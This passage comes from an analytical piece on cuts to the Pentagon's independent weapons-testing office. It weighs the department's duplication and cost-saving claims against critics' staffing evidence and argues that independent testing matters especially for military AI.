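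However, the Pentagon does not appear to have backed its claims by publishing the internal review, the basis for the $300 million figure or a list of programmes that the director's office delayed. The argument about duplication also depends on the services keeping their own testers, but the lawmakers' letter refers to the services reducing their test capabilities too.

Critics have better evidence about capacity. GAO had staffing data, the shrinking list and interviews with the people doing the work. Those people had lost colleagues and had an interest in describing the damage as serious, but the data support much of what they said. History also supports the critics, since Congress gave the office responsibility for live fire testing in 1986 after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* adds a concern specific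 to AI, that companies' ownership of their systems may leave the Pentagon without the data to check them.

Critics cannot yet show that the cuts have caused harm, partly because little time has passed and partly because a defect that nobody looks for can stay hidden until combat. The absence of a known case is therefore weak evidence that the cuts were safe. Some of the criticism is also about motive, which is harder to prove. Gabe Murphy of the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense told Military Times it was "suspicious" that the cuts came before a request for a huge increase in military spending.

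A second analysis can be worth having even if it mostly repeats the first. If the Army's testers found 90 of 100 serious faults, and the director's staff, using the same data, found those 90 and five more, then without the second analysis five more faults would reach the troops. The department could measure the value of the second analysis by checking how often the director's findings differed from the service's in past tests, and whose were right.

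The complaint about duplicated work is probably weaker for AI than for trucks or rifles, because where the services are short of testers with AI skills, a central team that moves between programmes would often give the first expert opinion on a model. The team could be quite small, since ten people who know how detectors fail might improve AI testing more than restoring all 81 civilian posts that are still missing.
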